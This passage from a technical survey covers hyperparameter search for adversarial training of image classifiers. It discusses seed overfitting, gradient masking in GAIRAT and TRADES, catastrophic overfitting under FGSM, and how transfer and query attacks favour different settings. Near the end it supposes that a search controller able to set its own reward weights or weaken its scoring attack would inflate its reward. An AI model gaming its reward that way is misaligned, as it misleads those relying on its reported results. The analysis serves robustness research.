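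### Settings that fit the tuning seeds

Tuning the controller's settings can go wrong in the same way as choosing the update interval. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned reinforcement learning agents on some random seeds and tested the winning settings on others. In the Acrobot task, a PPO agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum within 500 steps. The table gives the average number of steps, so lower is better. DEHB is an evolutionary search that tries many settings briefly and continues with the best.

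| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB found settings that did better on those seeds than random search's, but they did more than four times worse on new seeds. Performance dropped much less for random search. Adding tuning seeds helped random search at first, but brought no steady improvement beyond three. It didn't help DEHB at all on this task.

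Eimer and colleagues still recommend automatic tuning. On a set of video games, 64 runs of DEHB gave slightly better results overall than settings tuned by hand over 810 runs. They advise using separate seeds for tuning and testing, reporting both, and giving every method the same tuning budget. For a controller in adversarial training, this would mean fixing its settings and then training new target networks from new seeds.

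### LAS-AT's convergence theorem

Jia and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that LAS-AT's training settles down. Let F be the combined objective with all three reward terms, θₜ the target network's weights after t rounds, and φ the strategy network's parameters. Under several assumptions, they prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta F(\theta_t)\big\|^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,C}{T}}+\frac{5\,\delta\,K^2}{\mu}$$

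The left side is the average squared size of the gradient, which is zero where training would stop moving. The first term on the right shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. In that term, σ measures the noise in the gradients, Δ is how far F starts above its minimum, and C limits how fast the gradient can change. The second term, which does not shrink as T grows, depends on δ, the error in solving the inner maximisation, and on K, which measures how strongly φ affects the target network's gradient.

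The constant μ comes from the assumption that F is strongly concave in φ. This means that for any two parameter settings φ and φ′,

$$F(\phi')\ \le\ F(\phi)+\nabla F(\phi)\cdot(\phi'-\phi)-\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\phi'-\phi\|^2,\qquad \mu>0$$

A strongly concave function curves downwards in every direction and has at most one peak. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, and a strategy network that ends in a softmax can't. Adding 1 to every bias in the output layer adds 1 to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because the softmax divides out the common factor. F therefore stays constant along a whole line of parameter settings, where strong concavity would require it to curve. So μ must be zero, and the second term of the bound is then infinite for any error δ above zero.

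The theorem also doesn't quite match the algorithm. It bounds the gradient of the combined objective, but the target network's updates follow only the first term, the loss on the adversarial examples. A small gradient would mean that training had nearly stopped, which doesn't guarantee that the network is robust.

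## How scoring against one fixed attack misleads the search

When the same attack scores every setting, a search can run smoothly and still return a network that isn't robust. The search keeps the settings that score highest, and these may produce networks that resist that attack but are easily fooled by others.

### Robustness plus a gap

For a network trained with setting a, the measured robust accuracy S is

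$$S(a)=T(a)+G(a)$$

where T is the true robust accuracy and G, the gap, is the share of images on which the attack fails although an adversarial example exists. The search only receives S, so it can't distinguish a rise in T from a rise in G.

Picking the highest score therefore tends to pick a large gap. Suppose T and G vary independently across settings, with normal distributions and standard deviations σ_T and σ_G. The highest of n scores then comes with an expected gap that exceeds the average gap by

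$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_G^2}}$$

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows with n, so trying more settings makes the winner's gap larger. If both standard deviations are 1 point (an invented value), the winner compares with the average setting as follows:

| Settings tried | Lead in score (points) | Part due to true robustness | Part due to the gap |
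|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

This case is fairly harmless. The search exaggerates its progress by a factor of two, but true robustness still improves.

A few settings whose scores greatly overstate the network's robustness do much more damage. Suppose one setting in 100 defeats the scoring attack and so outscores all the others, however weak the network really is. A random search of n trials returns such a setting with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 trials, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. A REINFORCE controller would be even more likely to return one, because each time it drew such a setting, the high reward would raise the probability of drawing it again.

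### Overtuning

Ordinary hyperparameter searches have a related problem, because the validation score is a noisy estimate of the true error. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call it overtuning when the search replaces a good configuration with one that has a better validation score but a worse true error. If λ*ₜ is the configuration in the lead after t trials, the amount of overtuning is

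$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{t'\le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

where "test" is the true error. To compare different tasks, they divide this by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. A result above 1 means that the search ended with something worse than it started with.

Schneider and his co-authors applied this measure to published search records from seven earlier studies. Excluding searches in which tuning hardly improved the test result, about 60% showed no overtuning and about 10% ended up worse than they began. In a model fitted to 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, the odds of overtuning rose to about 2.4 times their initial level roughly three quarters of the way through, then levelled off. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) adds that the effect may become visible only after a search has evaluated many configurations, and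 that researchers have no agreed remedy.

Schneider and colleagues found that larger datasets and repeated cross-validation reduce overtuning, since both make the validation score less noisy. Neither would remove the gap left by a weak attack. If misleading gradients make PGD miss adversarial examples on one set of images, it will probably miss them on the next set too. Adding validation images therefore brings the score closer to T + G, not to T.

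### How PGD-10 ranks GAIRAT first

The comparison table in Jia and colleagues' LAS-AT paper contains a real example of this problem. It compares seven existing training methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture. One of them, FAT, stops PGD early to get milder adversarial examples. Another, LBGAT, guides the robust network with the outputs of a network trained on clean images.

| Method | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) |
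|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 60.64 | 40.30 | 20.3 |
| MART | 58.98 | 51.10 | 7.9 |
| AWP | 58.92 | 53.90 | 5.0 |
| TRADES | 56.75 | 53.40 | 3.4 |
| LBGAT | 56.25 | 52.23 | 4.0 |
| PGD training | 56.07 | 51.69 | 4.4 |
| FAT | 50.31 | 47.48 | 2.8 |

A search that scored these methods with PGD-10 would choose GAIRAT, which comes last under AutoAttack. GAIRAT's AutoAttack accuracy is 13.6 points lower than AWP's. Across these seven methods, the rank correlation between the PGD-10 and AutoAttack columns is about −0.1, so the PGD-10 ranking is almost useless for predicting the AutoAttack ranking.

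The true gaps may be larger than the differences in the last column, because AutoAttack itself can miss adversarial examples.

GAIRAT's weakness comes from how it weights the training images. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that an image's weight depends on the smallest number of PGD steps that fools the network on it. The fewer steps needed, the larger the weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the method, presents this as a way to keep the many well-defended images from outweighing the few that are still easy to attack. But PGD then determines how much each image counts in training and, when it is also the scoring attack, how good the result looks.

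Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, exposed the problem with a small change to PGD. They multiplied the network's output scores (logits) by 10 before computing the attack's loss. This can't change the network's answer, because the largest logit stays the largest, but it changes the gradient that PGD follows.

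| Training method | Ordinary PGD-20 (%) | PGD-20 with logits × 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

The change makes the attack weaker against the other two networks but almost 10 points stronger against GAIRAT.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to a stronger gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its size shouldn't matter unless it is so small that it rounds to zero. A change in direction seems a better explanation. For an image with label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

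$$\nabla_x L=\sum_j\big(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_j$$

where z_j is the logit for class j and p_j its probability. Each wrong class therefore pulls on the image in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and two wrong classes have 0.9 and 0.5. The closer rival then accounts for only 60% of the pull from the wrong classes, and the attack partly wastes its effort on the other one. After multiplication by 10, the closer rival accounts for 98%. If GAIRAT's small weights leave many images with logits close together, as seems likely, ordinary PGD would be badly aimed at exactly those images.

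A longer attack wouldn't have revealed the problem with GAIRAT. In tests by Jia and colleagues, increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowered its accuracy by only 1.9 points, whereas C&W, which uses a different loss, lowered it to 45.57%. For the controller from Nie and colleagues, however, switching from PGD-10 to PGD-50 was enough to reverse the ranking.

### Gradient masking

GAIRAT is a mild case of gradient masking. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but gradient attacks fail to find them because the gradients are misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a 2018 conference. Their designers had claimed that they were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partially.

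Those seven defences masked their gradients by design. For example, a step that isn't differentiable leaves the attacker without a gradient, and random changes to the input make each gradient unreliable. A search over ε, β or the learning rate can't add such a component, so it can mask gradients only by finding settings under which ordinary training produces a network with misleading gradients. This is harder to notice because it isn't visible in the design.

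Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- an attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many;
- an attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access;
- an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't fool the network on every image;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

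"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found no sign of gradient masking in the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. That makes PGD training a fairly safe starting point, but some settings of closely related methods do lead to masking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The gaps are largest when FGSM is both the training attack and the scoring attack. *Fast is better than free* introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the sudden collapse of FGSM training.

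Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gap between the two accuracies was then the full 86.7 percentage points. A controller rewarded with FGSM accuracy would receive its highest reward of the run at that epoch.

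FGSM finds the worst allowed change only if the loss is close to linear across the budget, so it can fail if training makes the loss more curved. Suppose the loss on an image rises until the change reaches 4/255, then falls to its original level at 8/255. FGSM steps straight to 8/255 and doesn't raise the loss, while PGD can stop halfway. This is consistent with experiments in *Fast is better than free*. When PGD attacked a collapsed network, more of its changes lay inside the budget instead of at the edge.

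Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

The value is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped sharply when the collapse happened. Adding a penalty that keeps the value high prevented the collapse, and Nie and colleagues used a penalty of this kind.

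Small changes in the attack settings decide whether a network collapses. In *Fast is better than free*, each FGSM attack starts from a random point, and the step size gave these results on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255:

| FGSM step size | Clean (%) | PGD-50, ten restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Robustness improved up to a step size of 10/255, but step sizes above 11/255 led to collapse, so the best setting is close to the worst ones. Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the collapse, because the collapsed network has the highest clean accuracy of the three networks.

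The perturbation budget ε has a similar threshold. With random starts and a step size of 1.25ε, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. The random start mainly makes the average perturbation smaller, and plain FGSM with a step size of 7/255 did almost as well without it, at 45.35% accuracy compared with 45.60%.

This failure is easy to catch, because even a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images reveals it. It is mainly a risk for searches that use FGSM throughout to save compute.

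### False robustness in TRADES

PGD-10 can also fail in this way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports that TRADES sometimes produces networks that score well under PGD-10 and badly under AutoAttack. Whether this happens can depend on the random seed alone. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and identical settings, the normal runs averaged 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.1% under AutoAttack, while the masked runs averaged 27.6% and 12.9%. Choosing the seed with the best PGD-10 score would therefore tend to select a masked run.

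The researchers counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This applies one of the warning signs from Athalye and colleagues, since an attacker who can use gradients should do better than one who can't. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked runs out of ten was:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
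|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Masking is more likely with small values of β, small batches and high learning rates. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were masked at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, but none were at 0.01. Masking also seems to depend on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 100, only one of six runs was masked at β = 1, and none were at β = 3 or 6.

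The usual value of β on CIFAR-10 is 6, so people who keep the defaults will rarely run into this. A search is more likely to, because it tries values far from the defaults and runs many trials. If one run in ten is masked, as in the bottom left cell, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one masked run.

Another experiment in the paper shows how this would affect a controller's reward. It used three runs on CIFAR-100 for each β, with the learning rate cut twice during training, as is usual in practice. The last two columns give the average of clean and robust accuracy, which is the reward with equal weights.

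| β | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Reward with PGD-10 | Reward with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 | 42.6 | 40.1 |

If the controller scored networks with PGD-10, it would choose β = 1, and that network would classify fewer than 5% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The three PGD-10 accuracies are so close that β = 1 scores highest whenever clean accuracy has a weight above about 0.08, so the choice doesn't depend on using equal weights. If the controller scored with AutoAttack instead, β = 1 would come last.

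The likely cause is the consistency term of the TRADES loss. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* suggests that the network can overfit to the attack used in that term and settle into a state where gradient attacks have little effect on its outputs. In some epochs of the masked run that the researchers examined most closely, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which should never happen with a working attack.

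Comparing PGD-10 with Square Attack after every epoch would take a lot of compute, so the researchers monitor a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If PGD has moved an image x to x′ and g is the gradient of the loss at x′, then

$$\text{FOSC}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot g$$

This estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. If every value has moved by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, the two terms are equal and the FOSC is zero, so the attack has converged. If the gradient has reversed since the last steps, the FOSC can be as high as 2ε‖g‖₁, so PGD has stopped at a point where the loss could still rise. In the masked run, the FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed.

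Some masked runs recovered on their own after an unusually difficult batch forced a large weight update. The repair imitates this. When the FOSC exceeds a threshold, it adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also does not save checkpoints whose FOSC is too high. With the same seeds that had produced masked networks, the repaired runs averaged 24.5% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.0% under AutoAttack, about the same as the normal runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, which often improves robustness, did not fix the problem.

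The repair adds little computation because validation already computes the adversarial examples. But the FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient, so a network that masks its gradients by making them tiny could still have a low FOSC. If the reward also favoured a low FOSC, it would push the controller towards such networks.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, a paper from June 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train the image classifier itself instead of tuning its settings. Half the time, the classifier samples a class from its output probabilities. The other half, it picks one completely at random to encourage exploration. It earns a reward of 1 if the class is correct, and REINFORCE then updates the weights.

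The experiments compare this with ordinary training, each with and without added TRADES and FGSM examples. The table shows the results for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. The PGD test takes 250 steps and limits the ℓ2 norm of the change to a generous 7.0. The last column shows how all four networks did on adversarial examples that PGD made against the network with ordinary training alone.

| Training | Direct PGD (%) | Square Attack (%) | Examples made against the ordinary network (%) |
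|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00 | 11.6 | 5.81 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial examples | 4.96 | 19.55 | 9.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77 | 11.96 | 8.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial examples | 48.63 | 32.41 | 30.88 |

When the network is trained without adversarial examples, the robustness it appears to gain from reinforcement learning is nearly all masking. Adversarial examples made for a different network fool it on more than 91% of the images, so its true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 8.29%, and direct PGD overestimates it by more than 40 points. Raising the budget from 1.0 to 7.0 also lowered its accuracy under direct PGD by only 14 points, from 70.11% to 55.77%. Such a weak response to a much larger budget is another of the warning signs above.

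PGD fails on the network trained by reinforcement learning because its steps partly cancel out. Successive steps on that network followed gradients with low cosine similarity, sometimes as low as −0.2, compared with about 0.8 on the ordinary network. The paper also concludes that this kind of training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

Adding adversarial examples seems to produce some real robustness, because the advantage over ordinary adversarial training remains under Square Attack and with transferred examples. It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from reinforcement learning. The networks that showed it trained for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the others, and the ordinary adversarial training was weak because it used FGSM with a budget of only 3/255. The paper also acknowledges that attacks designed specifically for these networks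 might find further weaknesses.

A search that scored models with direct PGD would rank reinforcement learning without adversarial examples 7 points above the alternative. But on transferred examples, that method has 8% accuracy, compared with 31% for the alternative.

### When a fixed attack ranks settings correctly

These failures don't mean that a fixed scoring attack always misleads the search. A search needs only the right ranking, not accurate scores. For two settings a and b,

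$$S(a)-S(b)=\big[T(a)-T(b)\big]+\big[G(a)-G(b)\big]$$

A large gap between measured and true robustness doesn't affect the ranking of settings if it is the same for all of them. The search ranks two settings wrongly only when the less robust one has the larger gap, and the gaps differ by more than the true robustness does. Schneider and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary tuning. A difference between validation and test error is necessary but not sufficient for overtuning, because the search uses validation error only to rank configurations.

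The table with GAIRAT also supports this defence. For the five methods other than GAIRAT and MART, scores under PGD-10 and AutoAttack differ by 2.8 to 5.0 points. Both attacks rank these five in the same order, so PGD-10 would have been a good scoring attack for choosing among them.

The results for LAS-AT are also reassuring, even though its reward includes resistance to a fixed PGD-10 attack. With LAS added, the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy went from 4.4 to 4.1 points for PGD training, from 3.4 to 3.9 for TRADES and from 5.0 to 5.6 for AWP. If the strategy network had learned to exploit PGD-10, the gaps should have grown much more.

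Weight decay is a less clear-cut example. In the experiments by Pang and colleagues, PGD-10 and AutoAttack gave the same ranking of the three values, but the gap between the two accuracies grew from 3.0 to 4.4 points as the scores rose. About a fifth of the improvement under PGD-10 therefore did not appear under AutoAttack. The ranking stayed the same because AutoAttack accuracy improved by much more than the gap grew.

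To show that a scoring attack is good enough for a particular search, researchers would have to measure how the gap varies across the settings that the search can reach. They could take a random sample of the trained networks, add the highest-scoring ones and attack all of them with something stronger. This requires no further training. Three results would support the scoring attack:

- The differences in gap between the leading settings are small compared with the differences in their scores.
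- The gap doesn't grow as the search finds higher scores.
- Both results hold over several seeds, since TRADES can give a masked and an unmasked network with the same settings.

A good correlation over the whole sample would be weaker evidence, as with the low-compute training runs that Mendes and colleagues tested, because the search has to choose among the best few settings. Testing only the winning setting isn't enough either, because it wouldn't show whether a lower-scoring setting was better.

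The stronger attack also gives only an upper bound, so this check can expose a bad scoring attack but can't prove that one is good. Proof is possible only for very small networks. *Fast is better than free* includes a rare example, in which the researchers calculated the exact robustness of two small MNIST classifiers with ε at 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Exact robust accuracy (%) |
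|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.66 | 96.7 |
| FGSM, random start | 97.53 | 96.8 |

The gaps are only 1.0 and 0.7 points, but PGD still ranks the two networks in the wrong order. The mistake hardly matters here because their true accuracies differ by about ten images in 10,000. At the larger budget of 0.3, the exact calculation took too long even for networks this small.

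## Settings tuned for one kind of attacker and tested on another

Splitting a score into true robustness and a gap, as in the previous section, assumes an attacker with particular knowledge and a particular budget. Even if the scoring attack finds every adversarial example within those limits, so that all the scores are accurate, the search may have picked the wrong settings if the deployed model faces a different attacker, and running the same attack for longer wouldn't help.

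### Transfer attacks and query attacks

Gradient attacks such as PGD need the target network's weights. An attacker without them (a "black-box" attacker) has two main options:

- In a transfer attack, the attacker trains substitute networks, called surrogates, and runs a gradient attack on those. The attacker then submits the altered images to the target and hopes that they fool it too.
- In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target itself and uses its answers to improve the next attempt. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, works this way and needs the target's output scores. Other query attacks need only the predicted class.

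An attacker who has the weights could also carry out either black-box attack. True robust accuracy, which accounts for every allowed change, is therefore a lower bound on the network's accuracy against both black-box attackers at the same ε. Adversarial training raises this bound. In an ordinary network the bound is close to zero, and accuracy under each attack depends on how hard it is for the attacker to find adversarial examples.

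Improving worst-case robustness seems to work well against black-box attackers. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models with ε at 4/255. LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended model but only 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained model from 2020. Models built to withstand AutoAttack resisted black-box attacks better, so Djilani and colleagues suggest using white-box robustness as a proxy for black-box robustness.

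### Opposite learning rates for the two attackers

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) measured how the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size affect robustness to each kind of attack. All the networks they tuned were trained normally on clean images, and adversarially trained models appear only in a final comparison.

Most of the experiments used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with different architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. Zimmer and Karame changed one setting at a time and averaged three runs. They also tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. The table shows the accuracy of a single network and of an ensemble of three, each trained on a separate part of the data. The default learning rate is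 0.1.

| Learning rate | Single: clean (%) | Single: transfer (%) | Single: query (%) | Three: clean (%) | Three: transfer (%) | Three: query (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 | 75 | 62 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| 0.002 | 91 | 15 | 20 | 85 | 63 | 35 |
| 0.008 | 93 | 1 | 23 | 90 | 38 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 0 | 26 | 92 | 2 | 44 |

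Zimmer and Karame report that lower learning rates improve robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while higher ones improve robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. These figures are percentage-point differences between the best and worst learning rates. In the ensemble, accuracy under the transfer attack is 64 points higher at a rate of 0.001 than at 0.4, and accuracy under the query attack is 28 points higher at 0.1 than at 0.0001. Changing the rate from the default of 0.1 could add 59 points under the transfer attack but nothing under the query attack, because 0.1 is already the best rate for the latter.

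Very low learning rates also reduce clean accuracy, but this doesn't fully explain the weaker resistance to the query attack. The ensemble's accuracy under that attack is about half its clean accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 and about a quarter at 0.0001.

The evidence on query attacks is weaker for the single network. Four of the experiments, one for each setting, include the same default configuration, and its accuracy under the query attack ranges from 26% to 34%. A difference of a few points between two learning rates therefore means little, although the drop to 13% at the lowest rate is probably real. The single network scored 27% with the smallest weight decay, 34% with a value of 0.00008 and 16% with the largest, which does not fit well with Zimmer and Karame's conclusion that more weight decay helps against queries.

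On ImageNet, the benefit against transfer attacks was much smaller. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but cut accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

### An explanation based on curvature

Zimmer and Karame explain the pattern through the smoothness of the loss. Training with a low learning rate can settle in a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply as the weights change, but a high rate takes steps too large to do so easily. Networks in sharp minima tend to have a loss that curves strongly as the input changes. Zimmer and Karame checked this on 100 images by computing σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input, and found that it grew as the learning rate fell.

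Strong curvature can help a query attacker, because a smaller change may be enough to fool the network. Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image, and c the rise in loss needed to change the answer. According to an earlier result that Zimmer and Karame use, a successful change δ must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\|g\|}-2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

The first term is the distance the attacker would need if the loss were linear, and the second is the most that curvature can shorten that distance. For example, if c were 1 and ‖g‖ were 2, raising σ from 0.4 to 1.2 would lower the minimum distance from 0.4 to 0.2.

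A transfer attack depends more on whether the surrogate's and target's gradients point the same way. A small step of length r along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about r‖g‖cos φ, where g is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two gradients. Zimmer and Karame compared targets with a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero for those trained at low rates, so a step that raises the surrogate's loss would barely affect the low-rate targets.

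Their formal argument about transfer is less convincing. They bound the probability that an adversarial example fools both networks, and the target's part of the bound is

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+s}{2}}\Big)-\sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is the target's average loss, ℓ is its smallest loss for any wrong label, B is a limit on the size of its gradient, and s is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. A larger target curvature σ raises the bound by making the denominator smaller, although Zimmer and Karame state that it lowers the bound. The bound falls only when s falls, so their explanation depends on the measured gradients rather than the theorem.

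A low learning rate may also work partly because it makes the target unlike the surrogates, which all used the default rate. An attacker who expected a low rate could train surrogates the same way, and the 64-point gain might then shrink. Djilani and colleagues found that a similar kind of matching, switching to adversarially trained surrogates, raised the success of transfer-based attacks on robust targets by 6.49 points on average. For BASES, which combines surrogates with queries, success against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

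### Searching for a compromise

Zimmer and Karame then looked for settings that resist both attackers, using a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II. It evaluates a population of configurations and favours those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other configuration is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It then mixes and randomly alters their settings to produce the next generation. The two objectives were clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies:

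$$\text{maximise}\quad \big(A_{\text{clean}},\ \min(A_{\text{transfer}},\,A_{\text{query}})\big)$$

The search covered 100 configurations in five generations of 20. Zimmer and Karame then chose the most robust configuration whose clean accuracy was at most 5 points below the single-network baseline. The table compares the results with those of the default settings and adversarial training.

| Model | Clean (%) | Transfer (%) | Query (%) |
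|---|---|---|---|
| One network, default settings | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| One network, tuned | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Seven networks, full data each, tuned | 90 | 47 | 46 |
| Five networks, separate data, tuned | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

For one network, the compromise gains 51 points against the transfer attack but loses 8 points of clean accuracy. Its 4-point gain against the query attack is within the range of results for the default settings. Ensembles come closer to resisting both attackers.

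The chosen settings don't suggest a general recipe. The single network used a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, with much less weight decay and a batch size of 1,024. The ensemble of five used a learning rate of 0.0017, ten times the default weight decay and a batch size of 32.

The adversarially trained model beats the tuned single network by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack, with only 1 point less clean accuracy. It is also about equally robust to both attackers. The conflict between them may therefore be much weaker in adversarial training, but Zimmer and Karame didn't vary its learning rate. They favour tuning because it needs less computation. They estimate that adversarial training takes up to 40 GPU hours per model, while their tuned networks needed far fewer epochs than the default ones, though the 100-run search also takes computation.

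### Agents trained at one attack strength

Two attackers can also use the same method at different strengths. Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task described earlier. Their attack shifts the agent's observations by a vector of length η, in the direction that a critic network expects to reduce the reward most. They started from one pretrained agent and continued its training in three ways:

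- at a constant strength of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5;
- at strengths drawn at random between zero and one of those five values;
- at strengths that their critic adapted to the agent's current state.

Schott and colleagues then tested every agent at strengths from 0 to 0.2. Training at constant strengths produced specialists, while random and especially adaptive strengths gave broader robustness. They plot the rewards as curves without listing exact values. In some additional tests, an agent trained at a constant strength did slightly better than the others at exactly that strength. A search that scored agents only at that strength could pick the specialist without measuring its performance at other strengths.

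Users of the adaptive method must still choose α, which sets how much of the achievable reward each attack must preserve. Values between about 0.5 and 0.8 worked best against attacks of strength 0.2. Schott and colleagues show that α also sets the trade-off between worst-case reward and reward without an attack. Roughly, the agent prefers a safer action when the gain in worst-case reward is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in reward without an attack. This ratio is 1 at α = 0.5 and rises to 4 at α = 0.8.

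Because training and testing used the same attack method, these results don't show that varying the strength helps against other kinds of attack.

### Choosing the attackers in the reward

A reward that covers several attackers can take the form

$$R=w_0A_{\text{clean}}+\sum_j w_jA_j$$

where the weights add up to 1 and each A_j is the accuracy under one attacker. Describing an attacker means stating what it knows, which changes it may make, how large they may be and how many queries it gets.

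For Zimmer and Karame's ensemble of three, the same measurements favour different learning rates depending on how the reward is defined. Among the learning rates in the table, a reward based only on the transfer attack would be highest at 0.001, and one based only on the query attack would be highest at 0.1. A reward based on the lower of the two robust accuracies would tie at 0.002 and 0.008, and using clean accuracy to break the tie would favour 0.008. A weighted average of the two robust accuracies would be higher at 0.002 than at 0.1 if the transfer attack had more than about 19% of the weight.

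A controller can't learn the reward's weights by maximising the reward. If it could set them, it would put all the weight on clean accuracy, which is always the highest of the three accuracies, and choose a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.4. Its reward would then be 0.92, even though accuracy under the transfer attack was at most 7% at those rates. A controller that could weaken the attack used to score it would inflate its reward in much the same way.

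Using the lowest accuracy across attackers removes the need to weight them, but someone still has to decide which attackers to include, and a rare attacker counts as much as a common one. The right list depends on how the model is deployed, which training can't reveal. For example, a public service that returns class probabilities is more exposed to Square Attack than one that returns only a label and blocks rapid repeated queries.

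The choice of weights can change which training method scores higher. In the CIFAR-10 test of CAS, also reported in the paper's conference version, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the norm-based attacks had half the total weight. CAS scored 0.9 points lower than random sampling on those attacks but 1.7 points higher on the others. If CAS's accuracies stayed the same, random sampling would score higher overall once the norm-based attacks had more than about 65% of the weight. In practice CAS would also train differently, because the weights affect its sampling.

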